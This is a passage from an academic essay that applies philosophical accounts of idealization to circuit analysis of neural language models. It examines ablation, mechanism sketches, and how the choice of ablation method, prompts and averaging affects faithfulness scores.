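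According to Potochnik, understanding a phenomenon requires grasping a causal pattern that the phenomenon really follows and that bears on what one wants to know. A more accurate description can make the pattern harder to see. For example, the van der Waals equation requires different values of its constants a and b for nitrogen and helium, whereas the ideal gas law describes what the two gases have in common. In *The Diverse Aims of Science*, she concludes that science, as an attempt to learn about the world, aims at understanding rather than truth. Science also has other aims, such as prediction and guiding action, and different aims may call for different models.

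In the 2017 book she describes idealization in science as "rampant and unchecked". She means that scientists in nearly every field rely on idealizations and put little effort into eliminating them or controlling their influence, even when the neglected factors are important causes.

Only some false assumptions are acceptable. Potochnik builds on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that a claim can contribute to understanding if it is "true enough", meaning that we can safely neglect its departure from the truth. For Elgin, this depends on how the claim is used. The assumption that molecules are points that do not interact is true enough for deriving the gas law, but it would not be as the central claim of a theory of what gases are made of. Potochnik also considers the purpose of the representation. A posit, which is anything the representation assumes or asserts, "is epistemically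 acceptable when its divergence from truth is insignificant", given both its role in the representation and the representation's purpose.

Her main example is the infinite population, an assumption that biologists use to set aside genetic drift. Drift is the change in how common a gene variant is that comes from chance, since some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. In a standard textbook model with N individuals, each carrying two copies of a gene, a variant with frequency p changes by chance from one generation to the next with a standard deviation of

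√(p(1 − p) / 2N)

For a variant that makes up half of the copies, this is 5 percentage points in a population of 50 and about 0.16 points in a population of 50,000. If N is infinite, this is zero, and only selection and any other causes in the model remain.

Biologists who assume an infinite population always know that the assumption is false, but whether it is acceptable depends on their purpose. A biologist who wants to understand how natural selection contributed to a trait can assume an infinite population, provided that drift has not swamped the effect of selection. A biologist studying drift cannot, because the assumption removes drift. A biologist who wants to represent every important influence on the trait can make the assumption only if drift was unimportant.

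### Which causes may a model get wrong?

Michael Strevens accepts that good explanations contain false assumptions, but sets a stricter limit on them. In the account that Rohwer and Rice quote, he divides an idealized model into a true part and a false part. The true part contains the difference-makers, which are factors whose change would change the outcome being explained. The false part points to factors that make no difference. When a physicist explains Boyle's law by assuming that molecules never collide, the reader learns from this false assumption that collisions do not matter here.

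Whether a factor makes a difference depends on what we are trying to explain. *Idealisations in Economics*, a Crooked Timber blog post that draws on Strevens, gives an example. Collisions between molecules may not matter to Boyle's law, but they matter a great deal to how fast a gas spreads from an open container, so a model that ignores them can be acceptable for the first problem and useless for the second.

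Potochnik and Strevens therefore agree that the question matters, but they disagree about which idealizations are allowed once it is settled. Suppose that a trait spreads from 10 to 70 percent of a population, and that a model with selection alone predicts 64 percent. If a biologist wants to explain why the figure reached 70 percent, drift made a difference. Strevens's rule then forbids a model that assumes there is no drift, but Potochnik allows the model if the biologist is interested in the part that selection played. She says the same about using the ideal gas law to explain a pressure that differs somewhat from the law's prediction because of forces between the molecules.

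A defender of Strevens could reply that this biologist is explaining a less exact fact, that the trait became common. Drift made no difference to that, so Strevens's rule permits the model after all. This reply removes much of the disagreement in practice. But Potochnik holds that even one precisely stated fact can have several good explanations, each about a different causal pattern, and Strevens's rule leaves less room for that.

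Kareem Khalifa, another philosopher in this debate, ranks explanations partly by how many difference-makers they cite. Potochnik reads him as saying that representing any difference-maker more truthfully always improves our understanding, and she thinks the gas law is a counterexample. Doyle and colleagues, who include Khalifa, also argue that a false assumption can sometimes serve understanding at least as well as a more accurate one. They discuss liquid helium, which changes at 2.17 K into a fluid that flows without friction. A model that treats the liquid as a gas of molecules that do not interact puts the change at 3.3 K, about 50 percent too high, but it correctly predicts that the change will happen.

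Another difficulty for Strevens is that a model's true and false parts may not be cleanly separable. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that many accounts of idealization wrongly assume that they are. The derivation of the gas law illustrates the difficulty, because it relies on the assumption that molecules do not interact to split Z into a separate factor for each molecule. Without this assumption, the rest of the derivation fails instead of leaving a smaller, true explanation, and a much harder calculation is needed in which every molecule's position affects the others.

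### Objections to Potochnik

Currie questions whether idealization is as common as Potochnik claims. If the term includes harmless omissions, idealization may well be rampant, but its frequency does not show that science is full of falsehoods. If the term covers only outright misrepresentations, such as treating a population as infinite, idealization may be less common than she supposes. Potochnik could answer that, however common idealization is, her argument requires only that some important explanations rely on false assumptions and that scientists keep using them when more accurate ones are available, as with the ideal gas law.

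Currie also suggests that Potochnik's view still makes truth an aim of science, because scientists seek truths about causal patterns. Potochnik largely accepts this. In *Truth and Reality*, she holds that scientists know the patterns themselves, and that the idealized model is false only as a description of the particular gas or population. This makes her rejection of truth less radical than it first sounds. In *Abandoning Veritism*, she says that she does not aim to prove a truth-centred account impossible. She objects that such accounts leave scientific practice puzzling, because if accuracy about the phenomenon were the goal, physicists would have little reason to keep using the ideal gas law where they could use a more accurate equation.

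Some explanations do not seem to depend on a general pattern. Komodo dragons are surprisingly large for predators on small islands. A pattern found across many islands helps explain how they survive, since cold-blooded animals need less food than warm-blooded ones of the same size. But a history of migrations, extinctions and changes in the land explains how these particular lizards came to live there. Currie argues that this history explains by following one lineage through time. Potochnik can call it a very specific causal pattern, though a pattern that occurs only once is hardly a regularity.

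A more serious worry is that appealing to different purposes could protect bad explanations. Morgan, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, a review with the same title as the book, raises the case of spandrels, which is what the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called traits that arose as side effects of other features. An optimality model explains a trait as the best available solution to a problem the organism faced. Morgan says that if the trait is a spandrel, such a model produces misunderstanding, and it does not help to say that the modeller was interested in selection.

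Potochnik's account has an answer, because it requires the phenomenon to follow the causal pattern the model describes. If selection did not produce the trait, that pattern is absent from this case, whatever the modeller's interests. But the modeller cannot tell from the model's predictions alone whether selection produced the trait, because a spandrel might happen to have exactly the shape that an optimality model predicts. To rule that out, biologists need evidence about what caused the trait, for instance from its development or from related species.

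Luo and Chua also object to the word "unchecked". They argue that scientists can compare a model with a less idealized model or with measurements, though they agree that nobody has a complete description of the world to compare it with. Physicists make such a comparison when they use the van der Waals equation to find out where the ideal gas law is reliable. Luo and Chua count this as de-idealization, even if the physicists then go back to the simpler law. Potochnik could accept these checks and still hold that many idealizations are permanent. Her own test seems to require them, since a biologist who assumes an infinite population must have some reason to think that drift did not swamp selection.

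## In what sense is a circuit an idealized model?

Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness in an altered network. They overwrite everything outside the circuit, so the circuit runs as if the rest of the network sent it a constant or irrelevant signal. In the intact network, these signals vary with the prompt. Using the altered network to explain the intact one therefore requires a false assumption, and philosophers' accounts of idealization can help judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

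### What ablation assumes

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, call ablation the simplest way to intervene on a neural network. It resembles a knockout experiment, in which biologists remove a gene to see what the organism does without it. Such an experiment involves no falsehood. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads do reach an average logit difference of about 3.10 when the other 118 heads send only their average outputs. Taking this result to show how GPT-2 small works on an ordinary run introduces a falsehood.

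The input to a component of the circuit on prompt x can be written as a sum:

input(x) = c(x) + r(x)

Here c(x) comes from the prompt's initial vectors and the rest of the circuit, and r(x) comes from everything outside the circuit. Ablation replaces r(x) with zero, an average or the value from another prompt. A researcher who wants to explain the intact network by the circuit alone has to treat r(x) as if it equaled one of these substitutes.

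The size of the error from mean ablation depends on how the component responds to its input. Suppose that r(x) is 0.2 on half of the prompts and 1.0 on the other half, and that the component outputs only the part of this signal above 0.5. It outputs 0 on the first half and 0.5 on the second, for an average of 0.25. Under mean ablation it receives 0.6 every time and outputs 0.1. Treating r(x) as constant therefore gives the wrong output on every prompt and the wrong average. If the component passed its input on unchanged, the output would still be wrong on every prompt, but the average would be right.

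Zhang and colleagues traced information about the object to the S-Inhibition Heads, and this information is a real signal of this kind. An account that treats it as constant can explain the model's right answers almost as well, but leaves out a cause of many of the model's errors.

The assumption would be fairly safe if the parts of a circuit interacted much more with one another than with anything else. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mechanistic explanation calls this property near decomposability. A transformer's design does not guarantee it, because every layer can use whatever earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Researchers have to find out how far it holds for each circuit.

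### When an omission becomes a falsehood

A diagram of Wang and colleagues' circuit shows 26 heads and the connections between them, and leaves out the other 118. If the diagram is only meant to show some of the heads that matter and how they affect one another, the omission is an abstraction. Barez and colleagues also call the circuit framework a high-level abstraction that captures critical computational patterns.

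The claim that the circuit does the task by itself is an idealization, because it is false of the intact network. Méloux and colleagues list two key assumptions of mechanistic interpretability that together come close to this claim: that a simpler algorithm than the full network can explain its behaviour, and that a sparse subset of the network executes that algorithm. Researchers often make weaker claims that may simply be true, such as that a circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on a set of prompts.

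A circuit diagram can leave out components without misdescribing them. To compute a logit difference, however, the researcher has to assign some value to the 118 heads outside the circuit, and any fixed value misdescribes what those heads do. Dropping the B term from the virial expansion similarly misdescribes a gas, because it treats B as zero. A circuit can therefore be an abstraction when drawn as a diagram and an idealized model when someone runs it.

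Descriptions of single components can be idealized too. McDougall and colleagues' rule does not account for 23 percent of a negative head's effect. Someone who uses the rule to say that the head only suppresses copied words treats that 23 percent as if it did not exist.

### Circuits and Weisberg's three kinds

Weisberg classifies idealizations by the reason for the distortion, and circuit researchers have more than one reason.

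Much of what circuit researchers do looks minimalist. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuit discovery as identifying a minimal subset of the computational graph responsible for a specific behaviour. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion serves this aim, as do programs that keep the smallest set of edges with a high enough score. A researcher who wants only the core causes has no reason to restore the other edges when faster computers become available.

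But minimalist idealization is supposed to leave out only what makes no difference to whether the phenomenon occurs or to its essential character. A search program that stops at a score of 0.8 does not check whether the edges it discards meet this standard. They may include many small causes, or a few large ones that cancel out. Whether a circuit contains the core causes also depends on how the phenomenon is defined. The 26 heads are a good candidate if the phenomenon is that GPT-2 small usually ranks the right name above the repeated one, but not if it includes which prompts the model gets wrong, because the heads reproduce few of those errors.

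Other practices look Galilean. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers for later research. Marks and colleagues kept one circuit small enough to label by hand, a limit that better automated methods could remove. Zhang and colleagues extended an existing circuit to cover errors it missed. Each simplification reflects what researchers could manage at the time, and they or others have reason to reduce it later.

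However, Galilean idealization aims at a complete and accurate representation, and a neural network's weights already provide one. Researchers can run GPT-2 small exactly on a laptop, whereas Galileo had no vacuum to experiment in. Millière and Buckner point out that one could in principle write a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this would be useless for explaining its behaviour in a specific context. Adding components to a circuit until nothing is missing just reproduces the network. The Galilean reading therefore makes sense only if researchers also work out what each added component does, since they already have an accurate representation and are postponing an understanding of it.

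Multiple-models idealization is the hardest kind to find. One candidate is the pair of circuits in Wang and colleagues' study. The 13-head circuit is simpler and comes closer to the model's average performance, while the 26-head circuit better predicts what happens when heads are removed. A researcher could keep both and choose between them according to the question, but Wang and colleagues used the smaller one to show that faithfulness is not enough. Separate circuits for separate tasks do not count as multiple-models idealization, because they describe different behaviours and need not conflict. The groups of prompt-specific circuits that Franco and colleagues found do not count either, since each group covers its own prompts.

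A model of a network need not be a circuit. Barez and colleagues mention studies from the 1990s of recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one item at a time. Researchers sorted such a network's internal activity into a set of states and described its decisions as moves from one state to another. This kind of model leaves out individual components, so it could complement a circuit of the same network.

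Wang and colleagues' criteria encourage different kinds of idealization. Minimality favours a short list of core causes, while completeness requires everything the model uses, including backup heads that contribute very little on an ordinary run. The 26-head circuit is a compromise between the two.

### Fleisher's defence of imperfect explanations

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) gives the most developed argument for treating explanations of neural networks as idealized models. It defends a method other than circuit analysis, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a single decision by fitting a simple substitute model.

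Suppose a network labels a photograph "wolf". LIME makes many altered copies of the photograph, such as by greying out different regions, and records how the network classifies each one. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies most like the original. In a linear model each region adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so the user can see which regions mattered most. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

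Critics, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, object that methods like LIME offer rationalizations instead of explanations. Fleisher sets out what he considers the best version of this objection:

1. The explanation consists of a model that computes a different function from the original network.
2. That model is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different answer from the network.
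3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, such explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. A linear model is not a deep neural network, and if it matched the network perfectly, nobody would need the network. He rejects the third premise because successful scientific models also differ from what they represent and match it imperfectly. His examples include the ideal gas law and a model biologists use to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. The model describes repeated exchanges between two bats in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bats live in finite groups and reproduce sexually, but the model still helps to explain how sharing could evolve.

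These examples refute the third premise as a general principle, but they do not show that LIME gives understanding. A model can also be simple and false because it is bad. Fleisher therefore describes three benefits of idealization that also serve as evidence that a misrepresentation is an idealization and not a mere distortion:

- **Simplification:** it makes the model simple enough for people to understand.
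- **Flagging:** it marks some factors as making no important difference, often by giving them an obviously false value such as zero.
- **Focus:** it sets aside some real causes so that people can see the causal pattern that interests them.

Fleisher argues that LIME has all three. Its linear models are easy to read, it greys out regions that did not matter, and it considers only small changes to the input, which are often the ones people can act on. This evidence can be overturned, because the model must also fit the data and make useful predictions. Fleisher notes that Mittelstadt and colleagues had made the same comparison but took LIME's similarity to scientific models as a reason for doubt.

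### What carries over to circuits

Circuits have an initial advantage over LIME because they are parts of the network they explain, while the coefficients in a LIME model do not correspond to anything inside the network. A Name Mover Head, for example, is a component with its own trained weights. Given the same input, it computes the same output in the circuit as in the full model, and researchers can test claims about it by intervening on it.

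The first premise of the rationalization objection still holds for a circuit as a whole, because 26 heads with the rest of the network ablated compute a different function from all 144 heads together. It holds even more clearly for the three-step procedure that Wang and colleagues used to describe the circuit, which would leave no name to output when both names occur twice. Defending circuits as explanations therefore also requires Fleisher's reply, and his three benefits apply to circuits to different degrees.

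A circuit also simplifies the model it explains, though less fully than a LIME explanation does. Almost anyone can read a list of important regions in a photograph, but following seven classes of attention heads takes some training, and a circuit with hundreds of unlabelled edges may not be intelligible to anyone.

It is more doubtful that a circuit's omissions flag what is irrelevant. When a physicist treats molecules as points, competent readers know this is false and infer that molecular size hardly matters. They can't infer the same about a component missing from a circuit diagram. It may have no effect, an effect just below the cutoff, or a large effect that another omitted component cancels. In Marks and colleagues' circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21, the omitted nodes plainly matter, so a reader who assumed they were irrelevant would be misled.

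Fleisher discusses a difference between LIME and the physics examples that turns out to favour circuits. Physicists can derive the ideal gas law from a more complex model by letting certain quantities go to zero, but nobody obtains a LIME model from a network in this way. Fleisher replies that flagging does not require such a derivation. For a circuit, however, one is available. Let each component outside the circuit send

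λ × (its actual output) + (1 − λ) × (its average output)

Setting λ = 1 gives the full network, and setting λ = 0 gives the circuit under mean ablation. So the circuit is a limiting case of the network, much as the ideal gas law is a limiting case of the van der Waals equation.

A real gas behaves more like an ideal one as its pressure falls, so physicists can say where the ideal gas law is reliable. The intact network always runs at λ = 1, so it has no direct equivalent of low pressure. The nearest equivalent would be a class of prompts on which the components outside the circuit stay close to their average outputs. A researcher who identified such a class would have a principled reason to trust the circuit on those prompts.

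Of the features of idealized models, the focus on a particular pattern applies best to circuits. A language model processing a sentence about Mary and John also tracks grammar, topic and much else, and Wang and colleagues' prompts and logit difference pick out one pattern among these. On Potochnik's view, an idealized model may neglect real causes outside the pattern of interest. The chosen prompts limit the range over which the explanation is supposed to hold, as LIME's small changes to an input do.

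### Leaving out what nobody understands

Fleisher describes idealizations as deliberate misrepresentations and notes that scientists understand the limits of the gas law well. Researchers often understand the limits of a circuit less well. A biologist who assumes an infinite population knows that the assumption removes genetic drift, and can calculate how large the drift would have been. A circuit researcher ablates the rest of the network on purpose but may not know what it was doing. For example, Wang and colleagues could not have judged the object's influence on errors to be negligible, because they had not identified that influence.

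A circuit can be an idealization even if researchers don't know what it leaves out. Weisberg requires the distortion to be intentional, and ablation is intentional. Potochnik requires only that scientists make the assumption without regard for its truth. But it is hard to justify an omission as harmless for some purpose without knowing what has been left out, or at least how much it affects the results that matter for that purpose.

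Fleisher responds to a related worry about LIME, that if nobody fully understands the original network, nobody can tell a good model of it from a just-so story. He answers that scientists are in roughly the same position whenever they study something complex. They can understand climate change or the evolution of bats only through models, and they trust those models because the models fit the evidence, predict well and have other theoretical virtues. He concedes that LIME and similar methods often disagree about which features mattered, so well-supported uses may currently be rare.

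This answer is only partly convincing for circuits. Network researchers have better access to their subject than climate scientists do. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that researchers know all of a network's weights and can run any experiment on it and observe all the consequences. They can therefore measure the effect of a remainder they cannot yet explain. But a good average fit can hide a circuit's limits. The 26-head circuit scored high even though it failed to reproduce most of the full model's errors.

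The history of the gas law gives some reason for more patience. Until physicists had a theory of molecules, they could learn where the law held only by testing it. The theory later helped to explain why the law failed elsewhere. Research on the 26-head circuit has made some similar progress. Someone who wants to explain the model's right answers can now deliberately ignore the object, knowing that this simplification will not work for the errors. The case for using the circuit as an idealized model is stronger and more specific than it was in 2022, although the circuit itself has not changed.

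### Circuits as mechanism sketches

An incomplete circuit might instead be an unfinished description. This reading comes from mechanist philosophers, who hold that scientists often explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, what those parts do and how they are organised. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) developed this approach for neurobiology and molecular biology. A mechanism sketch is such a description with acknowledged gaps.

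Psychologists use functional analyses to break a mental capacity into simpler operations. In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue that a functional analysis is a sketch that omits some structural aspects of the mechanism. The sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation once researchers fill in those aspects.

The term "mechanism sketch" fits circuits only loosely. In Piccinini and Craver's cases, researchers know the operations but not the structures that carry them out. Circuit researchers often have the reverse problem, because they can locate an MLP layer exactly without knowing what it contributes. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza already describes functional analyses of deep networks as mechanism sketches, but those analyses leave out the physical hardware, which rarely affects which answer a network gives. A circuit leaves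 out other computations in the same network, which often do affect the answer.

Kästner and Crook show how a sketch can be filled in. They argue that researchers should study trained networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour into sub-functions and finding the parts responsible for each. Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how neurons that respond to simple patterns feed into neurons that respond to lines, which feed into curve detectors. They then set the weights of a new network by hand according to this account, and it responded to test images much as the original did. This test requires no ablation, and the hand-built network does not rely on unexplained parts of the original, so its success is evidence that the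 description itself is nearly sufficient.

If a circuit is a sketch, researchers need to know how much detail it needs. According to Rabiza, Craver's earlier work requires a mechanistic explanation to detail all causally relevant parts and operations, with no gaps or placeholders. Critics have taken mechanists to mean that more detail is always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* report that Craver denies this and accepts that scientists often have good practical reasons to omit details. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver 2023) restates the position that Craver developed with David Kaplan. To explain how a system works, a model must reveal something about the system's internal mechanism, but it need not describe everything, and additional details do not automatically make it more explanatory.

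Whether a circuit can omit a detail depends on whether the detail is relevant to the phenomenon. Krickel and Kohár, in *Beate Krickel and Matej Kohár on the Completeness of Mechanistic Explanation*, say that Craver and Kaplan treat the phenomenon as a contrast. This suits circuit research, because a logit difference measures a contrast. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally is irrelevant to why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", so a circuit for that contrast can omit it. The same head may be essential to why the model prefers "Mary" to "the". But Krickel and Kohár argue that mechanists have yet to show how to determine which details are relevant to a contrast. Kästner and Crook likewise see no general criterion for sufficient mechanistic understanding, because people want it for many purposes.

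Whether a circuit is read as a sketch or as an idealized model affects what researchers should do about the parts it omits. Suppose a critic points out that a circuit lacks the backup heads. A researcher who offered it as a sketch of everything the model can use for the task has to add them. A researcher who offered it as an idealized model of ordinary runs can leave them out permanently, because they contribute little to those runs, but must say what the idealized model is for and show that the omission does not distort the pattern in question. A sketch requires less defence, since the researcher makes no claim about its gaps, but it also leaves more work to do. Galilean idealization, like a sketch, calls for later improvement, but it fills the gap with a false assumption in the meantime.

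The graph alone does not show which reading is right. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver support a claim about what functional analyses are with reasons about what they should be. Calling a circuit a sketch raises a similar problem, because the label is partly a recommendation to keep working on the circuit. A reader gives an example that fits both readings in a comment on *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post that introduced Piccinini and Craver's paper. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon modelled how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits, and by the commenter's account the model was about 90 percent accurate. The commenter suggests that the model could be a mechanism sketch or a highly idealized account of the task, and that it is explanatory to some extent even if nobody fills in the details.

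Mechanists can accept both readings. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, argues from a mechanist position that idealizations are indispensable for systems as complex as brains. Without them, a model might be as complex as what it is supposed to explain. One idealization he defends is modelling a single phenomenon in a mechanism that has many functions, as a circuit for one task does.

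Different omissions from the same circuit can therefore need different treatment. The unexplained MLP layers in Wang and colleagues' account are gaps in a sketch, because the model fails at the task without them and the researchers left them for later work. Ignoring the object is an acceptable idealization when explaining the model's right answers but not its errors. Even a researcher who regards the whole circuit as a sketch relies on an idealization when quoting its faithfulness score, because the experiment that produced the score had to substitute something for the omitted parts.

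## What does a faithfulness score measure?

Researchers who score a circuit must choose what to substitute for the parts it omits. They also choose which parts to ablate, at which positions in the text and on which prompts, how to measure performance, and how to average the results. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. A score such as 87 percent therefore depends on both the circuit and how it was tested.

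Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already compared some of these choices, and Miller and colleagues tested a larger set on three published circuits, which they left unchanged. Wang and colleagues' circuit chooses between two names, another completes the documentation of a Python function in a small four-layer model, and the third recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Wang and colleagues' circuit originally scored 87 percent, but other reasonable methods gave it scores above 100 percent or below 0.

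### What replaces the omitted parts

Each kind of ablation makes a different false assumption about the rest of the network. Li and Janson proposed a less common kind, optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with whatever constant harms the model's performance least.

| Ablation | What the test assumes about the rest of the network |
|---|---|
| Zero | It sends nothing |
| Mean | It sends the same average signal on every prompt |
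| Resample | It responds to a different prompt |
| Optimal | It sends the least harmful constant signal |

The next word on Wang and colleagues' prompts should be a name. Mean ablation preserves this information, so the circuit doesn't need to supply it. Zero ablation removes it, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model output a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly determines the task.

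They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly, because a compiler wrote its weights from a short program. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with identical information. An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding methods on this model. The methods used resample ablation, but the study compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and found that all three perfectly recovered the circuit that resample ablation requires.

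Resample ablation can also give the circuit misleading information. In the sports task, the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole model with average activations, it named the right sport about a third of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. With activations from the other prompt, neither the fully ablated model nor the circuit ever named the right sport. The researchers who found this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not present the circuit as complete, so the result doesn't refute them.

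*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeated its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in languages with little training data, found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

More recent circuits are still sensitive to the choice of ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that makes fewer connections carry a behaviour, and tests the resulting circuits with activations from an altered prompt. When mean ablation was used instead, circuits for the Python task scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third.

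### Which parts to ablate, and where

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Suppose head A feeds heads B and C, and all three are in the circuit but the connection from A to C is not. Ablating every node outside the circuit leaves that connection working, but ablating every edge outside the circuit cuts it. Edge ablation is therefore a closer test of the circuit diagram.

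Wang and colleagues specified the connections in their circuit but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. The median score was well over 100 percent in the version closest to the original description, which kept connections active only at the text positions Wang and colleagues had specified. A stricter test does not always lower the score, because cutting a connection can remove signals that interfere with the task as well as signals that help.

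A researcher can let a head run throughout the text or only at the positions where the circuit gives it a role. This choice had opposite effects on two of the circuits. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored consistently lower when heads ran throughout the text, while the Python circuit scored low when they ran only at their assigned positions. The Python result suggests that the circuit's heads contribute significantly at positions the description leaves out.

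Some tests ablate only part of what lies outside the circuit. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the circuit consists of neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer. The test replaces the other neurons from layer 16 onward with their averages, but leaves all the attention heads and the earlier MLP layers running. The baseline that defines a score of 0 ablates all the heads and neurons. A circuit containing no neurons could therefore score above 0, because much of the model would still be running.

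Researchers can also ablate the circuit itself and measure how much performance falls. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports this drop alongside faithfulness. The two results can disagree. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, one way of selecting heads in a Llama model gave high faithfulness when all the other heads were zero-ablated, but removing the selected heads reduced performance much less than removing the heads in the study's main circuit. The high faithfulness may have come partly from removing other heads that interfered with the task.

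Another variant runs the model on an altered prompt but replaces the circuit's activations with those from the original prompt. Miller and colleagues point out that this is a looser test of whether the circuit works alone, because information from the original prompt can reach the answer through connections outside the circuit.

### Prompts and metrics

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored higher on prompts when the repeated name came first than when it came second. Its score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more prompts to calculate the average activations, whereas Wang and colleagues had used about seven per sentence template.

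The wording of the prompts can change which circuit a program finds. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied this in GPT-2 and Pythia models using three tasks, which were choosing between names, making verbs agree with their subjects, and completing a range of years. They measured the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either. On the verb task in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to sentence template, and the groups shared almost no edges.

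Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one prompt that favoured the wrong verb forms on another. Their score was the total probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. On a prompt beginning "The teachers the parent", the full model scored 0.12, the circuit found on that prompt scored 0.07, and a circuit found on a prompt with a different structure scored −0.22. They doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. That doubt goes further than their evidence, which comes from a few tasks and small models, although Rai and colleagues also found that many circuits do not carry over to variants of the same task.

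A program may find different edges when given a new sample of prompts, even if the prompts come from the same templates. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and searched for a circuit on each set. The circuits found with their new edge-scoring method overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, a leading method. The new circuits were not consistently more faithful, so faithfulness scores alone would not have shown the improvement in overlap.

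The metric determines which differences between the circuit and the model affect the score. Suppose that a circuit lowers the logits of both "Mary" and "John" by 1 and leaves all other logits unchanged. The logit difference between the names stays the same. But if the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 49 percent, the circuit gives it only about 26 percent, because other words now have a larger share of the probability. KL divergence, which compares the two complete probability distributions, would register this change. Likewise, the Python circuit's scores differed when Miller and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer instead of how often that answer came first.

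### How averages hide errors

In a hypothetical example, the full model's logit difference is 4 on each of four prompts and the fully ablated model's is 0. A circuit's logit differences on the same prompts are 7, 6, 3 and −1.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Recovery | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 175% | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 150% | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | −25% | 5 |
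| Average | 4 | 3.75 | 94% | 2.75 |

The circuit recovers 94 percent of the logit difference on average, but it is off by 2.75 on a typical prompt and gives the wrong answer on the last prompt. Its overshoot on two prompts offsets most of its shortfall on the others. Similarly, the ideal gas law is accurate for nitrogen at 100 atmospheres partly because two larger errors cancel.

Miller and colleagues found a wide spread of this kind in Wang and colleagues' circuit, with scores on some prompts in the tens of thousands of percent. They argue that when a circuit's scores vary this much, its good average may be partly due to very high and very low scores balancing out, and they recommend testing the worst case as well as the average.

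The order of the calculation also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts instead gave substantially higher scores. Suppose the example had a fifth prompt, on which the full model's logit difference is only 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.6. The circuit recovers 600 percent on this prompt, although it is off by only 0.5. Averaging the differences first gives 15.6/16.1, or 97 percent, while averaging the five percentages gives 195 percent.

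Wu and colleagues argue that most extreme scores on single prompts arise in this way. They study unfaithfulness, the distance between f and 1. For one prompt on the verb task, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges but about 80 for some larger circuits. Adding edges should generally bring a circuit closer to the model, but on a single prompt a small circuit can match the model's output by coincidence, and a larger one can lose that match even though it resembles the model better overall.

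The full model's effect on that prompt was close to zero, so dividing by it turned a modest gap into an enormous score. The worst scores tended to occur on prompts where the model's effect was weak, even though the gap between circuit and model, before division, tended to be larger where the effect was strong. Wu and colleagues also found that when the effect weakens, the contributions of the most important edges shrink more than those of the minor ones. The minor edges that a circuit omits then make up a larger share of what remains, which worsens its score.

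They conclude that this variation is largely harmless and that researchers should average before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did. Averaging first gives little weight to prompts on which the model scores the competing answers almost equally, and it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In the four-prompt example, unfaithfulness is 0.06 when averaging first and 0.69 when calculated for each prompt and then averaged.

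Wu and colleagues weaken one of Miller and colleagues' reasons for concern, because a score of 10,000 percent need not mean that a circuit behaves very differently from the model. The concern that a circuit may differ from the model on particular prompts remains. The 26-head circuit differs from the model on most of the prompts that the model gets wrong, but these are fewer than 1 percent of all prompts, so an overall average hardly reflects them.

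### Scoring circuits of many sizes

A larger circuit can usually reproduce more of the model's behaviour, so comparing one program's small circuit with another's large one would be unfair. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore has each program produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's edges to all of them. It calculates f for each and summarises the resulting curve with two numbers:

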